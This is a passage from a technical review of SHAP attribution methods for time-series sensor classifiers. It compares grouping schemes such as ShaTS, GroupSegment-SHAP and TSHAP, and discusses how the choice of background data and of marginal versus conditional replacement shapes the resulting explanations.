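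A hit can also mislead, because a method may name the attacked device even though the detector relied on something else. The researchers divided each stretch of 1,000 seconds into training, validation and test parts, so windows from the same attack could appear in both training and testing. This makes it more likely that the detector learned to recognize particular attacks by signs that need not involve the attacked device.

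The comparison also mixes the effect of grouping with sampling error. ShaTS used up to 880 coalitions to estimate each device's value, while KernelSHAP used 3,428 to estimate all 690 cell values together. For the six processes, ShaTS's sampling rule includes every possible coalition, so its values are exact for the chosen background, while KernelSHAP's were rough estimates.

Sampling error could account for much of the gap on AIT504. If that sensor's readings alone had determined the output, exact cell values would have summed to the sensor's own value. A drop from 91.7% to 17.8% would require large interactions with other devices or poor estimates, and poor estimates seem more likely with about five coalitions per value. Franco de la Peña and colleagues did not estimate the cell values until they stopped changing before adding them up, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

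The ShaTS results are better evidence for the practical advantage of grouping. With devices as players, a longer window adds readings to each player but no new players. ShaTS's running time therefore stayed nearly constant as the window grew from 2 to 60 seconds, while KernelSHAP soon needed more than the one second available before the next reading. Grouping makes it possible to get a usable estimate with much less computation, even if the two procedures would agree given unlimited computing.

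### GroupSegment-SHAP: blocks of related channels

GroupSegment-SHAP treats a group of channels over a run of time steps as one player. Its attributions therefore show when the important readings occurred, which is lost when a player covers a whole channel, and which group of sensors they came from, which is lost when a segment covers all channels. Kim and Park group the channels by statistical dependence and place the segment boundaries where the distribution of the readings changes.

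To measure dependence, they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n observations of two channels, it is

HSIC = tr(HKHL) / (n − 1)².

Each entry of K measures how similar the first channel's readings are at two moments, and L does the same for the second channel. H subtracts the average similarity, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The score is high if moments that look alike in one channel also tend to look alike in the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, it can detect that one channel is the square of another.

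A clustering algorithm then uses these scores to divide the channels into groups. It picks the number of groups from a gap in the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the scores. This happens once, on up to 3,000 training observations, and every explanation reuses the groups. The observations pair readings from the same time step, so the scores can miss a relationship in which one channel follows another after a delay.

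Each group then gets its own segments. For every possible boundary, the algorithm calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the readings on either side. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the left part, plus the average within the right part, minus twice the average between the parts. It is zero if all three averages are 0.6, but rises to 0.8 if the average between the parts is only 0.2, which suggests that the signal has changed.

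The algorithm accepts a boundary if randomly shuffling the readings would produce a discrepancy that large in only about 5% of cases, then searches again on each side. Shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring readings, so the algorithm can treat even a slow drift as a sudden change. A minimum segment length and a maximum number of segments limit how many false boundaries it adds.

On the phone data, this grouped the window's 1,152 cells into about 36 players on average. Evaluating every coalition would still mean computing about 69 billion values, so Kim and Park sample the order in which the players arrive. They replace hidden readings with the channel's mean.

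### Deletion scores and the closest competitor

Kim and Park compared the method with five others on activity recognition. They spread each player's value evenly over its cells, replaced the highest-ranked cells with channel means, and measured the area under the classifier's loss curve, which is larger when the loss rises more. They repeated the test with a transformer and with Mamba, a network that carries a running state through the sequence.

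| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 3.96 | 3.33 | 3.79 |
| SequenceSHAP | 3.45 | 2.87 | 3.56 |
| TSHAP | 3.09 | 1.51 | 3.36 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.29 | 0.83 | 2.47 |
| WindowSHAP | 1.91 | 0.79 | 2.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

GroupSegment-SHAP ranked first with all three networks. Kim and Park report an average improvement of about 1.7 times over the other time-series methods across four datasets, but GroupSegment-SHAP led SequenceSHAP by only 15%, 16% and 7% on the activity data.

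SequenceSHAP (Jiang et al., 2024) also divides the window into segments of consecutive time steps. It uses the same boundaries for every channel and gives each channel its own value within each segment. It is the most useful comparison because it already locates evidence in both time and channel, and mainly lacks channel groups.

The low scores further down the table are harder to interpret. All the methods had the same budget of classifier runs, so KernelSHAP's estimates for its 1,152 players are very noisy. Kim and Park also describe WindowSHAP as grouping mainly along the time axis, although its published version gives each channel separate players. If they ran it with the channels merged, its score is weak evidence of how the original method performs.

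A separate test on the activity data varied only how the channels were grouped. HSIC groups scored 3.23, groups based on ordinary correlation 2.71, single channels 2.05 and random groups 1.68. Random groups did worse than single channels even though they reduced the number of players, so having fewer values to estimate does not alone explain the advantage of the HSIC groups. Hiding unrelated channels together seems to make the explanation less precise.

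The same test is a reason for caution about GroupSegment-SHAP's lead over SequenceSHAP. GroupSegment-SHAP scored 3.23 with its standard grouping in this test and 3.96 in the main comparison. The paper does not explain this difference of 0.73, which is larger than the 0.50 lead over SequenceSHAP in the main comparison. A paired test found that lead statistically significant across the samples, but the score evidently depends on details of the set-up unrelated to the choice of explainer.

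### What dependence groups can and cannot say

HSIC sorted the phone's nine channels into five groups:

- total acceleration along z
- total acceleration along x and y
- body acceleration along x and z
- body acceleration along y, with rotation around z
- rotation around x and y

One group combines accelerometer and gyroscope channels, so its value does not show how much each sensor contributed. To compare the sensors, an engineer would need to group the channels by sensor, as ShaTS does, even if that lowered the deletion score.

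The groups also separate some related channels. Body acceleration is calculated from total acceleration, yet the two never share a group. This is probably because HSIC is computed on readings pooled from all six activities, and the direction of gravity changes so much between standing and lying down that it dominates total acceleration. Because the two are in separate groups, some coalitions still combine a person's body acceleration with an average total acceleration that does not match it.

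Keeping the groups fixed is a further simplification, because channels that move together during a walk may be unrelated while the person sits. Kim and Park recalculated the groups for each segment of artificial data in which the dependence between channels changed halfway through. Overlap with the correct cells rose from 0.531 to 0.545, well within the variation between runs, and running time rose by about 70%. One set of groups looks reasonable on this evidence, although the test covers only one kind of change.

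Another artificial test measured how well each method recovered a known answer. The data had 12 channels and 100 time steps, divided into four channel groups and five time segments, and one or two of the resulting blocks determined the target. GroupSegment-SHAP's average overlap with the correct cells was 0.403, compared with 0.324 for SequenceSHAP and less than 0.09 for the other four methods. Kim and Park warn that the test may favour their method, because the correct answers have the same block structure as its players. A pattern that moved from one channel to the next would be a harder test, since no single block would fit it.

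### Why changing the boundaries helped here

Kim and Park's comparison with fixed windows seems to conflict with Papadeas and colleagues' finding that equal segments usually do as well as more elaborate ones. But on the electricity-transformer data, shift-based segments did better only when related channels were grouped, and did worse by about the same margin when each channel was separate.

Grouping channels had a larger effect, raising the score by 7.7 points with shift-based segments and by 2.5 with equal ones. It also cut the average number of players from 41 to 24. This raises the question of why shift-based boundaries help only when channels are grouped.

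Alignment may be part of the answer. Suppose the load and a temperature reading both respond to the same event. If the algorithm segments them separately, noise can put the boundary at step 60 in one channel and step 66 in the other. Some coalitions will then include the whole event in one channel but only part of it in the other. A joint group has one boundary for both channels, and the algorithm can use both signals to find it. Equal segments also line up when each channel has the same number of segments, which would explain why equal segments did better without groups. Kim and Park did not test this explanation.

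Papadeas and colleagues did not use dependence-based groups, so their study could not have found this combined effect. Two of their eight methods also segmented each channel separately, which is the setup where shift-based segments did worse than equal ones on the transformer data. Their closest counterpart to MMD was kernel change-point detection, which they ran with a linear kernel to save time. With that kernel, the method detects only changes in the mean, whereas Kim and Park's version can also detect changes in variance or in the relationship between channels. For example, a person who starts to tremble without changing posture would change the variance of the signal but hardly change its mean.

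The tasks and scores also differ. Papadeas and colleagues studied classification and, in one of their tests, replaced important readings with those of a typical series from another class. Kim and Park measured forecast error after replacing readings with channel means. A segment that ends at a change in level can look more important under mean replacement because its readings may all lie far from the mean.

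Neither study compares shift-based segments with equal ones within channel groups on activity data. For a TCN that classifies such data, grouping channels first, according to the question, and starting with equal segments is better supported. Treating the accelerometer and gyroscope as two groups with four segments each gives eight players, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

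## Choosing the background data that replaces hidden readings

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to "walking upstairs" for a window of phone sensor readings from someone climbing stairs. If the background windows come from people lying still, the average probability for that class is about 0, so the attributions sum to 0.9. Most of the credit will probably go to whatever distinguishes movement from rest. If the background windows come from people walking on level ground, the average might be 0.1. The attributions then sum to 0.8, and the credit goes to whatever distinguishes climbing stairs from level walking. The attributions explain the difference between the classifier's output for this window and its average output for the background, so the choice of background can change which readings get credit even when the totals are close.

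*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows how the choice of background affects attributions for a network trained on the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solution circles around two lobes. With the average state as the background, a gradient-based attribution method treated the two lobes almost symmetrically. With a state on the left lobe as the background, importance was close to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. The paper warns that an "important" variable may just be the one furthest from its background value.

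If a player's readings equal the background readings in the same cells, hiding the player changes nothing, so by the dummy axiom its Shapley value is exactly zero. A gyroscope on a motionless phone reads about zero, so with an all-zero background it gets almost no credit for a "sitting" prediction, even if the classifier relied on those near-zero readings.

Efficiency holds for every background, so checking the sum of the SHAP values will not expose a badly chosen one. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports the same limitation for a simpler method that reveals groups of inputs in one fixed order. That method's contributions always add up exactly, but changing the baseline can change each group's share.

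### Zeros and channel means

Filling hidden cells with zeros takes little compute, but the physical meaning of a zero depends on the channel. A zero from the gyroscope means the phone is not turning, and zero body acceleration means it is not speeding up or slowing down. Total acceleration includes gravity, so a phone at rest registers 1 g, and zeros on all three axes mean the phone is in free fall.

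Many engineers standardise each channel before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zero represents the channel's mean. If total acceleration along one axis has a mean of 0.8 g and a standard deviation of 0.4 g, a zero inserted before standardisation reaches the network as −2, while a zero inserted afterwards represents 0.8 g. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that includes the baseline or reference distribution. For sensor data, reporting a "zero baseline" is incomplete unless the researcher also says whether the zeros were inserted before or after standardisation.

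On/off devices cause a different problem. If 0 means that a valve is closed and 1 that it is open, filling hidden readings with zeros represents the valve as closed, which may be a sign of a fault. If each state has its own binary column, as in the ShaTS experiment, filling every column with zeros represents no state. The mean is no better, since a valve that is open 70% of the time gets a value of 0.7, which is neither open nor closed. The median would be 1, which represents an open valve.

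Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested whether classifiers treat zeros as missing information. They trained ROCKET, a linear classifier that uses the outputs of many random convolutions, on 49 two-class datasets and then gave it a series of zeros. On 42 of the datasets, ROCKET assigned one class a probability above 0.95. With an all-zero background, SHAP therefore usually compares the input with a series that the classifier confidently assigns to one class, and the user may not know which class.

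Replacing hidden readings with channel means at least keeps the values within the usual range, but it produces a flat line, so the explanation credits both an unusual level and any movement around it. For "walking upstairs", much of the credit may therefore go to evidence that the person is moving at all, which walking on level ground would also supply. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses the median of each clinical variable, so that importance reflects how far a value departs from a typical one. It chose the median over another reference because the median gave better faithfulness with every attribution method it adapted.

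### Average windows

An average training window has a separate mean for each cell, so it can have a shape, depending on how the windows were cut. Heartbeat recordings that all start at the same point in the beat have an average that still looks like a heartbeat. Activity windows start at arbitrary points in the walking cycle, so peaks in some windows cancel troughs in others. If K windows contain cycles of equal size and random timing, the amplitude of their average is typically 1/√K of the original. With 10,000 windows, that is 1%, so each channel of the average window is almost a flat line at the channel's mean.

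Averaging can also produce readings that are impossible for a person at rest. If gravity lies along the x-axis when a person stands and along the z-axis when the person lies down, the average of the two readings is 0.5 g on each axis. Its magnitude is 0.71 g, but a motionless phone must measure 1 g.

A class-balanced average first averages the windows within each class and then averages those class means. In a plant dataset where 95% of windows are normal, the plain average mostly reflects normal operation, while the balanced average gives half the total weight to faults. In a dataset with similar numbers of windows per activity, the two averages are nearly identical. Balancing does not prevent cycles in different windows from cancelling out when they are averaged.

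In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) compared the balanced average with zeros as background data for attributions used to select channels. They explained a fast convolutional classifier, kept the channels with the highest scores, and retrained three stronger classifiers on only those channels. They computed attributions with both sampled Shapley values and feature ablation, which hides one player at a time.

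The artificial data had 40 channels, half of them informative. With the balanced average as background, Shapley sampling selected nine of the 20 informative channels and ablation selected 19. With zeros, Shapley sampling selected two and ablation four. Neither method selected a useless channel with either background. On four real datasets with 50 to 144 channels, the balanced average raised mean accuracy from 66.6% to 69.2% with Shapley sampling but lowered it from 68.9% to 66.5% with ablation.

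Serramazza and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the Military Press exercise data. The researchers had mean-centred those recordings, so zero may already have reasonably represented a typical reading. Retraining accuracy is also indirect evidence about a background, because the selected channels can be useful even when the explanations of single windows are poor. The result fits the earlier finding by Papadeas and colleagues that zeros and the average series usually perform alike on real data.

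### Recorded windows and noise

Sampling real training windows avoids both cancelled cycles and impossible postures within the borrowed readings, because each window contains an actual walk or rest. If a whole device is one player, its on/off columns also remain consistent. The borrowed readings can still clash with the visible ones. Learned imputers are meant to reduce such clashes by filling the gaps with readings that fit the visible ones.

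The user can also choose the comparison by choosing the sample. With a random sample, SHAP shows what separates this window from the training data as a whole, and with a sample of level walks, it shows what separates the window from level walking. Using a sample from the same person removes some of the differences in gait and in how the phone was worn.

Random noise can also replace hidden readings, but independent noise in every cell is a strange signal for a sensor. At 50 readings a second, it corresponds to a phone rattling violently, and a convolutional network may well respond to the rattling. Noise has given better results on images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, replaced the usual black background image with Gaussian noise in a gradient-based method. With this change alone, the method outperformed two versions of a method that relies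 on a generative model, in tests that delete or insert pixels on three datasets and with two classifiers. Both the method and the data differ too much from SHAP on sensor windows for this result to support using noise there.

### TSHAP: two players at a time

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which the baseline heavily affected the quality of attributions. For time series, the most direct test of this effect comes from TSHAP, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim designed to be fast enough to run with many backgrounds.

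Like the sliding version of WindowSHAP, TSHAP moves a segment w along the series and treats it as one player and everything outside it as the other. With a single background series b, the segment's Shapley value is

φ(w) = ½ [ f(x) − f(x with w hidden) + f(x with only w visible) − f(b) ].

The first difference is how much the classifier's output falls when the segment is hidden and the rest is visible, and the second is how much it rises when only the segment is visible. Each position requires two new runs of the classifier. In the experiments, the segment covered 10% of the series and moved five steps at a time, so a 200-step series had 37 positions and took about 75 runs per background series. TSHAP interpolates the values for positions in between.

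Like WindowSHAP, TSHAP also turns segment values into step values by averaging over the segments that contain a step and dividing by the segment length. For each position, the two players' values sum to f(x) − f(b), but the step values need not. Suppose three foot strikes lie far apart and the output rises by 0.9 only when all three are visible. Hiding a segment that contains one strike lowers the output by 0.9, and showing that segment alone adds nothing, so the segment gets the average, 0.45. The steps around each strike receive 0.45 in total, so the three strikes together receive 1.35. If the strikes were three players in a single game, each would get 0.3.

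The excess arises only when at least three moments act jointly and span more than one segment length. With two strikes, each would correctly get half the total. A person who takes two steps a second makes about five strikes in a phone window, so such joint effects are quite possible. The ends of the series add a smaller distortion. If a segment of 20 time steps moves one time step at a time, an isolated contribution from the first time step enters the total at only 18% of its size. TSHAP's values for each time step therefore give a smoothed picture of where the evidence lies, and users who need efficiency should compute one game for the whole window.

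A second version, TSHAP ROI (for "regions of interest"), is meant to undo the smoothing. It keeps every segment whose absolute value exceeds a tenth of the largest and merges neighbouring ones into regions. It then computes a new two-player value for each region, spreads it evenly over the region's steps, and assigns zero to all other steps. Three separate regions can still receive too much in total, for the same reason as the three strikes. *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (Skandali, 2026) calls for the same caution because it uses the two-player formula on segments found by change-point detection.

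### What changing the background did

Le Nguyen and Ifrim built artificial series of 200 steps, each flat except for two short sine waves. A hand-written classifier estimated each wave's frequency by counting its cycles and returned "positive" if the two frequencies summed to more than 60. The researchers set the correct attribution for every step in a wave to that wave's frequency minus 30, and for all other steps to zero, so a wave counts against "positive" if its frequency is below 30 and towards it if above.

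They then ran TSHAP on 30 test series with five backgrounds. The table gives the cosine similarity to the known answer, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction and 0 for no relation. The middle column gives the average probability of the class predicted for the background.

| Background | Probability | Cosine similarity | Seconds for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | −0.174 | 0.06 |
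| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.708 | 0.06 |
| Class-balanced average | 1.00 | 0.646 | 0.07 |
| All 30 training series | 0.62 | 0.906 | 5.95 |
| Two waves of frequency 30 | 0.54 | 0.911 | 0.07 |

Replacing hidden readings with zeros fails because an all-zero signal has a frequency of zero. Compared with that signal, every wave raises the sum, so even a slow wave can only push the prediction towards "positive". In the known answer, however, a wave of frequency 20 is evidence for "negative". The explanation may correctly describe the difference from an all-zero signal and still give the wave the wrong sign when the researchers score it against the known answer.

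The regression experiment supports this interpretation, since an all-zero background worked well once it matched the question. The model in this experiment returned the sum of the frequencies itself. An all-zero background gave a similarity of 0.922 for explaining why the sum differed from 0, and a background of series with sums between 75 and 85 gave 0.941 for explaining why it differed from 80.

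### The decision-boundary rule

For two-class problems, Le Nguyen and Ifrim propose choosing a background whose average output is close to 0.5, and they take these results as support for the rule. The predicted class changes at 0.5, so attributions that sum to f(x) − 0.5 explain why the window fell on its side of the boundary, and their total is positive when the model predicts the positive class.

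The experiment alone cannot establish the rule. The known answer already measures each wave from half the threshold, so a background at the threshold was bound to do well. The probabilities also explain only part of the pattern. Zeros and the class-balanced average both had a probability of 1.00, but their similarities were −0.174 and 0.646. This is probably because averaging 30 series leaves small ripples, and a classifier that counts cycles can respond to a ripple of any height.

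An average of 0.5 can also come from either a single ambiguous series that scores 0.5 or a set in which half the series score 0 and half score 1. An accurate classifier produces the second kind on balanced data, so almost any random training sample will satisfy the rule. Both kinds did well here, but the ambiguous series was available only because the researchers had written the classifier themselves. For five real datasets, they used the whole training set because none of their single-series backgrounds satisfied the rule.

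### How TSHAP compared with other methods

Le Nguyen and Ifrim also compared TSHAP's two versions with seven alternatives and a random baseline, using the training series as background. Precision is the share of steps marked as relevant that were in fact relevant and had the right sign, and recall is the share of relevant steps that a method found. LEFTIST and LIMESegment fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered series and do not compute Shapley values. For the last column, the researchers explained a classifier on the five real datasets, replaced the 10% of readings that had the strongest attributions, and measured whether the probability moved in the expected direction.

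| Method | Cosine | Precision | Recall | Seconds | Real-data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding segment | 0.906 | 0.486 | 0.975 | 5.95 | 0.213 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 5.95 | 0.183 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9.32 | 0.194 |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | 0.802 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 533.99 | 0.153 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 55.91 | 0.176 |
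| Shapley value sampling | 0.801 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 7.86 | 0.091 |
| Feature ablation | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| LIMESegment | 0.267 | 0.144 | 0.378 | 488.13 | 0.196 |
| LEFTIST | 0.623 | 0.325 | 0.838 | 0.09 | 0.110 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.191 | 0.496 | 0.00 | 0.027 |

The two TSHAP times are for running both versions together. On the artificial data, TSHAP is faster than the sliding version of WindowSHAP, and their similarities are practically equal. Feature ablation's similarity was within about 0.1 of both, and it ran in a fraction of the time. Using training series instead of zeros as the background data improved TSHAP's similarity by 1.08, far more than switching between most of these methods would.

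The real-data scores are less convincing. The researchers replaced readings with zeros, which they had just shown to be informative for a similar classifier. On the Wine dataset, random attributions scored 0.154 and TSHAP's sliding version scored 0.059. LIMESegment, the weakest real method on the artificial data, came second on the real data. All the series had a single channel and two classes, so the study did not test how TSHAP handles several sensors or how its rule works for six activities.

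### More than two classes

Le Nguyen and Ifrim suggest splitting a problem with many classes into several two-class problems, such as "upstairs" against everything else. The rule is awkward to apply to these problems. If a background sample contains equal numbers of all six activities and the classifier is accurate, the average probability of "upstairs" is about 0.17. Reaching 0.5 would require filling half the sample with upstairs windows.

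For a window with an output of 1, this would lower the attributions' total from 0.83 to 0.5. By linearity, the new values are an average of comparisons with other activities and comparisons with other people climbing stairs. The comparisons with other climbers have a total near zero and mostly add differences in gait or timing. The prediction can also change below 0.5. With probabilities of 0.40 for "upstairs", 0.35 for "walking" and 0.25 for "downstairs", the classifier already predicts "upstairs".

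A better adaptation is to choose a specific activity to compare against. The user can explain the logit for "upstairs" minus the logit for "walking", which is zero exactly where the two are equally likely, and use recorded walks as the background. Those walks lie well on the "walking" side of that boundary, which is appropriate if the question is how this window differs from a walk. If there is no specific activity to compare against, an equal number of windows from each activity is a reasonable default, even though its score is not 0.5.

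### Faults and normal operation

An operator who asks what is wrong with a plant wants a comparison with normal operation, so the natural background is a set of normal windows. This breaks the rule that the background should score near the decision boundary, because a good detector gives normal windows a fault probability near 0. If a window scores 0.95 and the normal windows average 0.02, the attributions sum to 0.93 and account for the whole departure from normal. With a background that averages 0.5, they would sum to 0.45 and account only for the part beyond the boundary. If the engineer mixed in fault windows to reach 0.5, some coalitions would replace a faulty sensor's readings with readings from another fault.

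Work on anomaly detection generally uses normal data as the background, which suits an operator asking why a reading was flagged as abnormal. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) fills hidden features of network traffic only from training records labelled benign. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) chooses baselines from the training points that its detector rates most normal, with scores close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

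This choice is also practical. *Anlu* (2026) points out that normal recordings are easy to collect, while representative faults are rare. In the ShaTS experiment, by contrast, about 12% of the background windows came from attacks. If the detector had classified every background window perfectly, its average output on them would have been about 0.12, and the attributions for an attack predicted with probability 1 would have summed to about 0.88. This reduction from 1 is small, but in some coalitions an attacked device's hidden readings would have been replaced with readings from another attack.

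A plant may have several normal ways of running. Suppose a tank spends 90% of its normal time filling and 10% draining, and a level sensor fails while it drains. A random sample of normal windows comes mostly from filling, so SHAP will give the open outlet valve credit for the alarm, although the valve should be open during draining. A background of normal draining windows removes that credit because the valve's readings match it. The same concern appears in the 2022 paper, which notes that when data has several normal modes, a selected baseline may represent only some of them. With *Anlu*, a detector that takes a reference recording as an additional input, the same stretch of signal can count as normal or anomalous depending on the reference.

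*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) automates the matching. For each anomaly, its method selects background data with a similar context, using cosine similarity weighted towards the features that matter most overall. This reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average across ten models, five datasets and five explanation methods. Some of that reduction is expected because similar background points give similar attributions, and more stable attributions are not necessarily more faithful. If the search includes the failing sensor, it favours normal windows in which that sensor had similar readings, and the explanation then understates the sensor's role. An engineer can avoid this by matching on operating mode, time of day or load, and leaving out the suspected channels.

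### How many background windows to use

The number of classifier runs is proportional to K, the number of background windows. For instance, *TGTV* (2026), which attributes faults in drone telemetry to time segments, evaluates every coalition once with each background window.

The final attributions are the average of K attributions, each computed with one background window. If the windows are sampled at random, the standard error of this average is the standard deviation of those attributions divided by √K. If the gyroscope's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across background windows, the standard error is 0.04 with 25 windows, 0.02 with 100 and 0.01 with 400. Halving the error therefore takes four times the computation. This sampling error remains even when the Shapley values are exact for the chosen windows.

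Published advice on how many background samples to use is mostly about tabular data. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of stray signal in a space telescope's camera, cites the SHAP software's documentation as recommending 100 to 1,000. In that study, using more than 250 improved neither reliability nor convergence. The model had only 23 inputs, and a sensor classifier that responds to the timing of footsteps could need more background samples. Computing the attributions with two separate background sets of the same size tests this directly. If the ranking of the sensors changes, the sets are too small for that ranking.

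An engineer comparing several windows should use the same background sample for all of them. Otherwise, a difference between two explanations may come from the samples rather than the windows. Replacing the sample with a few cluster averages saves computation, but averaging cancels out cycles in the readings unless the windows in each cluster are in phase.

Adding more background windows does not correct a biased sample. *RelShap* (2026) notes that heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background data can substantially distort SHAP explanations, but that the choice between training data and the full dataset hardly matters when their distributions agree. If every background window comes from the summer, 1,000 of them will give a precise comparison with summer, and SHAP may still attribute a January alarm to a heating pump that is running normally for that month.

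## Replacing hidden readings with values that fit the rest of the window

The mixtures that SHAP builds are not real recordings, even if every background window is. Suppose SHAP hides the middle second of a walk and fills it with a second of another person's walk. Where the two recordings meet, the vertical acceleration can jump from 1.4 g to 0.7 g between two readings 20 milliseconds apart. The steps also fall out of rhythm. If both people step every half second but the borrowed second is a quarter of a second out of phase, one gap between foot strikes shrinks to 0.25 seconds and another can stretch to 0.75 seconds.

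Hiding whole channels avoids abrupt jumps where replaced readings meet original ones, but it makes the channels inconsistent with each other. When someone lies down, gravity shifts from one accelerometer axis to another, and the gyroscope registers the turn. Replacing the gyroscope readings with those from a person sitting still makes the phone seem to have turned over without rotating.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in general terms. If d underlying quantities generate n readings, then apart from noise the readings must satisfy n − d constraints. The network is trained on recorded windows, which satisfy these constraints. Spliced windows usually break them, so the network's output on them can be almost anything. ShapeX fills the gap with straight lines, which removes the jumps but also erases any footstep there.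 The alternative is an imputer, a model that fills the gap with readings likely to occur alongside the visible ones.

### Two definitions of a hidden reading

Let X be a window drawn at random from the data, S the coalition of visible players and H the hidden cells. Marginal replacement defines the value of the coalition as

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) ],

and conditional replacement defines it as

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S ].

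In both, x_S stands for the visible readings of the window being explained, and E is an average over possible values of the hidden readings. Marginal replacement draws these values from all windows, while conditional replacement draws them only from windows that agree with x on the visible readings. The background average used so far estimates the marginal version.

The two definitions give the same value when every player is visible and when none is, so the attributions have the same total under both, and the choice affects only how SHAP divides that total. If the visible and hidden readings are independent, the division is also the same.

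### A classifier that ignores the gyroscope

Suppose a classifier reads only the accelerometer and returns 1 if the phone is moving and −1 if it is still. Half of all recordings contain movement, so the average output is 0. The gyroscope shows movement exactly when the accelerometer does. The coalition values for a window with movement are as follows.

| Visible sensors | Marginal | Conditional |
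|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerometer | 1 | 1 |
| Gyroscope | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only the gyroscope is visible, marginal replacement takes the accelerometer readings from a random recording, and the outputs average 0. With conditional replacement, the accelerometer must show movement because the gyroscope does, so the output is always 1. Averaging each sensor's contribution over the two orders in which the sensors can be revealed gives SHAP values of 1 for the accelerometer and 0 for the gyroscope with marginal replacement, but 1/2 for each with conditional replacement.

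The gyroscope receives half the attribution even though the classifier never uses it. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function v, not the classifier f, and the gyroscope changes v under conditional replacement. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses essentially this example to argue that conditional replacement is a mistake.

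### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues treat the classifier as a device whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, an experimenter sets it to a chosen value and lets the others vary as they normally would. The expected output is written E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] in causal inference, and for a classifier's inputs it equals the marginal average. The experiment changes only the numbers that enter the classifier, so it does not matter whether walking causes both sensors to move. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's background average was the right quantity, although they introduced it as an approximation to the conditional average.

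The paper also tests the point on summary features from the phone dataset. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four of the 561 features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They then compared marginal and conditional Shapley values with each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. The marginal values were closer. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the test measures how far conditional values differ from marginal ones and cannot establish that the marginal definition is right.

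In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect in a diabetes progression model that used three of ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven. They point out that this could make a model seem, in a fairness audit, to use a feature its designers had deliberately left out.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate, especially for sensor data. The direct method is to average the classifier's output over training examples that match the visible readings. With continuous readings, the only match is usually the window itself, so v(S) equals f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever player is added first then receives the whole total, so averaging over the orders gives every player an equal share, whatever the classifier does. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on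 how near a match has to be.

### The case for realistic windows

In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland built estimators of conditional values for tabular data. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), they argued that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Frye and colleagues give several demonstrations of this. Janzing and colleagues criticise the 2019 work by name.

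One experiment uses 20 features that all track the same on/off state, much like 20 sensors on one machine. In 1% of the examples, the first five features show the opposite state. A detector identified these outliers perfectly, and an explanation counted as wrong unless the five faulty features received the five largest attributions. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. The detector's scores showed that marginal replacement had created new outliers by mixing readings from opposite states. The criterion is somewhat too strict for marginal replacement, however, because a detector has to read both the faulty and the healthy features to notice that they disagree. Some of the credit given to the 15 healthy features may therefore accurately reflect how the detector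 works.

In a second demonstration, the researchers trained a network to predict income and then adjusted it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The average marginal value for sex over the dataset fell to zero in the adjusted network, while the conditional value stayed similar. The adjusted network could still infer sex from other features, which marginal values do not show.

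When the classifier is very good, the conditional v(S) approaches the true probability of the class given the visible readings, so the conditional Shapley values describe the information each input provides about the class. On data from a drug-use survey with ten yes/no features, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional Shapley value.

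### Explaining the network or the movement

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They first consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Using real loan records, they simulated applicants changing their highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal values than from conditional ones, because conditional values can give a high rank to a feature that the model ignores, and changing that feature doesn't affect the prediction.

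Their second case is a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. The researchers simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a gene the model had left out could still receive credit. When the researchers fitted the model in a way that spreads weight over correlated genes, marginal values spread the credit too.

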